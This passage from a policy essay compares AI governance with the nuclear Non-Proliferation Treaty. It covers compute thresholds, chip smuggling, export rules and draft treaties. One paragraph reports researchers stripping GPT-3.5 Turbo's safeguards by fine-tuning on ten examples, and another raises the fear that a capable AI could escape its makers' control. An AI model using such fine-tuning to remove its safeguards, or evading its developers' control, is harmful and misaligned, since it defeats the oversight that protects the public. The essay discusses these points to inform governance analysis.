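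Some developers publish their models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it despite American restrictions on chips and claimed that it rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. If this continues, protecting a closed model's weights will delay the spread of its abilities only by months, unless governments also persuade the developers of open models to withhold theirs.

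### Continuous value and private companies

Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is more like aircraft carriers or combustion engines, whose usefulness depends on how well they perform. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception.

If they are right, leaks do less damage in AI than in the nuclear case. A state that diverts enough uranium for one bomb can build it, while smuggling in a few thousand chips gives a state only part of what the leading states have. But continuous value also makes it harder to decide what members should renounce, because an AI agreement would have to draw its main line somewhere along a scale. The NPT could ban nuclear explosives and leave uranium enrichment, which is a matter of degree, to inspectors and suppliers.

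Some abilities may be closer to all or nothing. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can automate AI research. A developer with one could use it to find better algorithms without training anything larger, so a ban on large training runs would not stop its progress. A rival that got such a model six months later might fall steadily further behind.

Another common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that private companies lead AI development. It appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on the comparison. For chips, this difference matters less than it may seem, because governments already license the exports of private firms, and inspectors enter private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

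The officials who negotiated the NPT worked for states that had built bombs and knew how much material a bomb required. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret from competitors, so a government that wants to set a limit depends partly on what the companies choose to reveal. The companies also have commercial reasons to sell widely. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting profit ahead of national security, a charge he disputes.

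### How better algorithms lower the limit

The compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as researchers improve their algorithms and data, whereas the enrichment work needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls about sixfold a year.

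Suppose that governments ban training above 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one of the draft agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, and that this only just blocks some dangerous ability. After *t* years at a steady sixfold rate, a developer could reach the same ability with 10²⁴ ÷ 6ᵗ operations. To find when that figure reaches 10²², set 6ᵗ equal to 100:

*t* = log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

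By then, governments would have to have lowered the limit to 10²² to go on blocking the ability.

The drop matters because smaller training runs are easier to hide. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes roughly 950 chips for a month, and they would draw more than a megawatt. A run of 10²² takes about ten chips, which would draw about as much power as four electric ovens. Universities and small companies own clusters of that size, so the lower limit would affect many more people with harmless purposes.

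The rate is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until the limit must be 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.9-fold | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | Lowest estimate that Barnett cites | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate that Barnett cites | 1.1 |

The slowest rate follows from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and data of successive years, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years.

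Results from small models may underestimate progress in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help a great deal in large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. This also somewhat weakens the worked example, since some of the methods behind the sixfold rate might not work as well at 10²² operations as at 10²⁴.

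The rate could also rise. In November 2026 an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that limiting chips may slow the progress that undermines the limit, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

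Training is also only one way to add ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around a training limit. A developer can let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, train a smaller model on a stronger one's output, or adapt an existing model for less than 1 percent of the original compute.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that experts meet regularly to lower the limit, for instance when a new model matches an older one with less compute. That would require rules that governments can change quickly. States have never amended the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group took seven years to agree on its enrichment criteria. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 280,000 in that time.

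### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had generally assumed it used more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had accepted that threshold as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about fifteen months of it.

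*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had referred only to most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

The disclosure weakens the case for fixed thresholds more than the case for controlling chips. A run of half of 10²⁶ operations would still occupy nearly 50,000 H100s for a month, and a cluster that large is hard to hide. More worryingly, the disclosure implies that a rival with far fewer chips could catch up if it learned Anthropic's methods. Algorithms would then need protection too, and they are among the hardest inputs to protect. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research, but he also wants regulators to consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

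### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but some chips get past the restrictions. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

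In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. The company has introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Gomes reports that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. If each chip cost $30,000, the network smuggled more than 5,000 chips, which could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about a week if connected in one place. A single smuggling ring could therefore supply enough hardware to break the ban in the worked example, but not enough to match the largest American companies.

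Smuggled chips are also easier to use than the centrifuge parts that Libya bought but never turned into a working plant. An AI chip arrives finished, and a buyer with competent engineers can use it immediately.

Still, the controls may have an effect despite smuggling. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China about 15 percent. Smuggling had not closed that gap, though export controls are only one possible reason for it.

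A developer can also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This resembles letting a foreign customer operate the centrifuges in someone else's plant and take the enriched uranium home. A control that applies only when chips cross a border would miss this, but the data centre's owner could check who the customer was and how much compute it used.

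### AI as a service

A country can use AI over the internet without receiving the model's weights, just as it can buy reactor fuel without learning to enrich uranium. Customers send questions to a model in the provider's data centre and get back answers. The provider can check who they are, keep records, refuse some requests and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. For ordinary work such as translation, teaching or writing software, this access gives customers most of the benefit.

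The dangerous part of AI is harder to withhold than that of nuclear power. Electricity from a reactor cannot help anyone build a bomb, but an answer from an AI model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, so the provider has to judge each customer's purpose, much as nuclear suppliers do.

Customers may also be able to change the model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to remove the safeguards of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with only ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. A provider can refuse to customise its models or can test the results, but both make the service less useful. A customer who collects enough answers can also use them to train its own model, so the service can gradually pass on some of the ability it was meant to withhold.

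Dependence on foreign suppliers would be a grievance in AI, as it has been with nuclear fuel. According to research that Gomes cites, only 30 countries host public cloud centres with chips suited to AI, and the United States and China have almost as many of these centres as all other countries combined. Most governments would have to send their data abroad and trust the provider not to cut them off in a political dispute. There is a nuclear precedent for this risk, since France refused to deliver uranium to Iran even though Iran had a share in Eurodif's enrichment plant.

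Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored data centres would keep more users where someone can audit them than restriction alone would. He prefers open weights combined with safeguards built into the chips, which reflects what the customers want. A government that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its data in the country, and no one else can switch the model off.

Open models also limit what a provider can ask in return for access. Uranium suppliers could demand inspections because a country without enrichment had few other ways to fuel a reactor. A country that loses access to the best closed models can download an open model that is some months behind. That lag is a serious loss for a state competing at the frontier, but a government that mainly wants AI for its schools and hospitals could probably tolerate it.

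## Proposed AI agreements that sort states

Most proposals to sort states in AI begin with who may have chips, because chips are the AI input that governments can most easily withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import large numbers of the best chips only if it regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs in every member state, including those that lead in AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would let the great powers keep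 competing and focuses on keeping chips from terrorists and "small pariah states".

These are all proposals. The American government came closest to a real three-class structure in AI with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it issued without a treaty and never enforced.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI agreement | *Superintelligence Strategy* | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
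| **Classes** | Certified states and all others | Members and non-members | Great powers, other lawful buyers, and "rogue actors" | The United States and 18 allies, about 120 other countries, and adversaries |
| **How a state enters** | An international agency certifies its regulation | It joins | No formal entry | The US government puts it on a list |
| **What it gives up** | Unregulated frontier training | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | Nothing by treaty, though rivals may sabotage a bid for dominance | In the middle tier, chips above a quota |
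| **What it gets** | The best chips | Chips, and continued use of existing models | Chips under licence | Chips, with few limits for allies |
| **What outsiders face** | No large purchases of the best chips | No chips, and possibly attack if they pursue superintelligence | No chips | No chips |
| **How a state leaves** | It loses access to new chips | Twelve months' notice, and it gives up its large clusters | Nothing to leave | Only the US government can move it |

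### The Secure Chips Agreement

In Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would set safeguards and check that governments enforced them. A government might have to require advance notice of the largest training runs, have their risks assessed, and keep a register of every top chip in the country. Members would promise not to export such chips in quantity to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that failed the agency's check could try again later.

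On paper, no state is permanently exempt. The United States would need certification just as Saudi Arabia would, but Nvidia is based in the United States, so it seems very unlikely that anyone would withhold its chips from the country.

Exclusion from the agreement would harm a country more than exclusion does in the nuclear case, because chips go out of date within a few years, while enriched uranium can be stored almost indefinitely. A country that stockpiled chips and then lost its supplier would soon fall behind. The agreement also needs only a few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold the crucial parts of the supply chain. It would not affect ordinary electronics, since the chips it covers make up less than 1 percent of even high-end chips.

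Belfield accepts that critics could call the plan as unfair as the NPT, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely consist of American allies, so China would have to seek approval from a body run by its rivals. He replies that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the United States has since begun to consider licences for some of those chips.

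Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together and gradually absorb competing projects. Combining this project with the Secure Chips Agreement would produce three classes of states: the project's members, certified states that could buy chips, and everyone else. That would resemble the NPT more closely than the agreement alone would.

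### A ban that includes the leaders

The MIRI agreement has only two classes, members and non-members. Every member would have to prevent training runs above 10²⁴ operations on its territory. A run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that a developer with 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

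Members could keep buying chips and running existing models. Non-members could not buy chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing power in member states, unless members decided to stop that too.

Scher and colleagues want the leaders to stop because they think a partial halt would gain little time. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

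The ban would apply equally to all members, but the United States and China would have more power than the rest. The agreement's Executive Council would begin with only these two countries, and each could veto its decisions. Together they could amend the agreement for every member, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site, would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services to fill that gap.

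The agreement would also preserve an existing lead. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could keep using them and would not have to share them, but could not retrain them heavily. A state without such a model could not lawfully train one while the limit stayed in place, unless it obtained an exception. The cut-off would therefore work a little like the NPT's 1967 date, and governments that saw it coming would have a reason to train their best models before it took effect.

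*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. Each member would have one vote in a general conference. The council would have ten elected members and five permanent ones, which would be the permanent members of the UN Security Council and are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. These five would have no veto on the council, and a simple majority could order an inspection in any of them. Smaller states would find this fairer, but the United States and China would have less reason to sign it.

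Both drafts borrow the NPT's withdrawal clause, including the words "supreme interests", but make leaving harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three and use that time to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, after which it kept everything it had built as a member.

If any state, member or not, pursued superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. This threat is credible against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so those two countries' compliance would depend largely on their fear of each other. Scher and colleagues admit it is hard to predict whether the enforcement measures would succeed.

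### Keeping chips from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept a halt, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect the powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country lasting dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

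The non-proliferation part of their strategy applies to everyone else. A seller of advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and someone would have to report each resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also transmit their rough location and shut down if they crossed a border or their licence expired.

The strategy would also protect model weights, but only from terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping the weights from a rival superpower would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They also want governments to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

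This resembles the superpowers' cooperation behind the NPT. Hendrycks and colleagues give a later example from the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure nuclear material in Russia because neither country wanted it to reach a third party. A similar interest might lead China to guard its AI chips. But the strategy has no procedure for deciding which states are pariahs, and the United States and China would probably disagree.

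Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt with no verification and no threat of force, but the MIRI agreement includes inspectors and authorises force, which narrows the dispute. The remaining question is whether the leaders would ever sign. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and shared information about data centres.

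### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule created a worldwide licensing requirement and then relaxed it to different degrees for different countries.

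Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes a rule that exempted 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, from its main restrictions. The rule capped exports to about 120 countries and banned exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Each country in the middle tier had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. An H100 chip counts as 15,824 units, so the quota in H100s was

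790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year for one customer did not count towards a country's quota. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States, and companies that met American security standards could build much larger data centres.

The rule had three tiers, but the bargain differed from the NPT's. Countries in the middle tier had not renounced anything or agreed to the terms. India and Israel were in the same tier as Poland and Switzerland. A country could do little to move up, because the United States had chosen the allies by name instead of setting a test that others could pass.

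The rule was also much easier to undo than a treaty. BIS (2025) gave exporters until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after complaints from industry and American allies and partners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. BIS repealed the rule eighteen months later.

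### Chip exports in December 2026

In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which older restrictions remained in force. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that sales to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023 and says it applies wherever the company operates. The requirement therefore covered sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, even though nobody was enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

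The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. They restore the older licence requirements for China, Russia and some other countries. They also require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear buyers will pass chips on, but exempt sales there to American-owned companies that meet certain conditions.

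The most important addition covers rented computing power. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the controls on physical shipments.

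China can nevertheless buy some advanced chips directly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register in January, sets conditions for granting licences, one of which limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia delivered 400,000 units of an eligible chip to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China with BIS's approval. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, that would be four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years without special approval.

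The present system of chip export controls still sorts countries, but it has dropped the national quotas, so Poland, for example, is no longer in a capped tier. The system also sorts companies by where their owners are based, which was never necessary under the NPT. It remains an export policy rather than a bargain, because no government has to renounce a kind of AI in return for chips.

### Writing an entry test for AI

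An agreement with a permitted class would need something like Article IX(3), the NPT's one-sentence definition of a nuclear-weapon state. An AI version might read:

> For the purposes of this Treaty, a permitted State is one in which a developer completed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations before 1 January 2027.

Negotiators could change the number or choose a different test. The results below are estimates based on public figures.

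| Entry test | Who would probably qualify | What governments would race to do |
|---|---|---|
| **A training run above 10²⁶ operations** | The United States, with others uncertain | Finish very large runs before the deadline |
| **A training run above 10²⁴ operations** | The United States, China, arguably the United Arab Emirates, and perhaps others | Finish smaller runs, which many more could afford |
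| **A model that can automate AI research** | American developers first, with Chinese ones perhaps months later | Build the dangerous ability itself |
| **A tenth of the world's AI computing capacity** | The United States and China | Buy or make chips |

If a treaty applied the training test to individual companies, Anthropic might not get a licence, even though it is one of the strongest developers in the world, because it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Licensing states would avoid that problem, but an American start-up that had never trained a model would also get permission because a larger American company had passed the test.

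Lowering the number to 10²⁴ would clearly admit China, since Scher and colleagues put the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model at about 4 × 10²⁴. The Emirates would have a claim too. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers together and then by six:

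6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The institute trained the model on rented Amazon computers. If the treaty credited a training run to the country where the chips were, this run might count for another country. Any rich government could qualify by renting a data centre for a few months if the treaty instead credited the country that ordered the run.

The cut-off date matters as much as the number. The NPT's cut-off fell eighteen months before governments began signing, so no state could rush to meet it. A past date would prevent a race in AI too, but it would be harder to check who had met it. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, whereas most evidence of a training run is in the developer's own records. A company that had played down a run to avoid regulation would now have a reason to exaggerate it.

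A test of what a state's AI models can do would come closer to measuring what people fear. It would have to require that the state's own developers had trained the model; otherwise, any government could download an open one and pass. Because the best Chinese open models are only some months behind the leading American models, moving the deadline by half a year might decide whether China qualified. This test would also start the worst race, because states would qualify by building and demonstrating the capabilities the treaty was supposed to contain.

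Chips are the easiest of the three to count. According to the 2025 estimates that Gomes cites, countries other than the United States and China together had about a tenth of the capacity in large clusters, so a 10 percent test would admit only those two. Negotiators would still have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counted towards Malaysia's total. A race to buy chips would be less dangerous than a race to develop an AI ability, but American export licences would largely determine which other countries could compete.

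The MIRI agreement avoids these problems by naming the United States and China as the first council members, without an entry test. This is probably more honest than using a test, because whoever wrote the test would already know which states would qualify under each threshold.

### Whether to have a permitted class

The main argument for a permitted class is that the leading states will not join without one. The American plan of 1946 would eventually have bound every country equally, and it failed, whereas nearly every country joined the NPT. A government that leads in AI would have more money and military power to lose from a ban than other governments, and it could refuse to join.

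Some advanced work may also need to continue. Researchers may have to study powerful models to make them safe, and defenders may need such models against attackers who ignore the rules. Even the MIRI agreement lets its technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as safety tests and medicine. Scher and colleagues suggest that a single, globally monitored project might eventually be one of the conditions for lifting the ban.

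The NPT's permitted states already had nuclear weapons when they negotiated it, so the treaty accepted an existing danger, whereas an AI agreement with a permitted class would authorise states to create a new one. A government can also keep a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, while MIRI fears that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape its makers' control, whatever they intended to do with it. If MIRI is right, the permitted states would be the most likely source of a catastrophe, and their good record in other matters would offer little protection.

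The strength of this objection depends on which risk worries people most. A small permitted class makes sense if the main danger is a terrorist using a model to design a virus, because it limits the number of holders. But if the main danger is loss of control, such a class exempts the developers closest to that danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower can reasonably prefer a permitted class to no agreement, but if it is anywhere near 10 percent, exempting the leading developers is very hard to defend.

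Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states, a permitted class could at least accept compulsory inspection, as the two smallpox laboratories do. Inspectors could examine training plans and stop a run that looked dangerous. Inspection would make the class safer and a little fairer, but the other members would still depend on a few countries for a technology that affects most of their economies.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China rejected "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Secure Chips Agreement, with an agency of American allies, is the kind of group China objects to. The MIRI agreement would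 give China a veto, so China would find it harder to turn down on those grounds, but other countries could then make the same complaint about China.

In 2026 the leading companies themselves began asking for limits. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk.

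Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and evaluators would work inside the laboratories. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape the rules in their favour.

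These proposals would put the heaviest duties on the most advanced developers, whereas the NPT requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. But as American legislation, they would not bind Chinese companies. If the American lead is still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a single 90-day wait would use up half of it, so American companies would have a strong reason to want China to accept the same delay.
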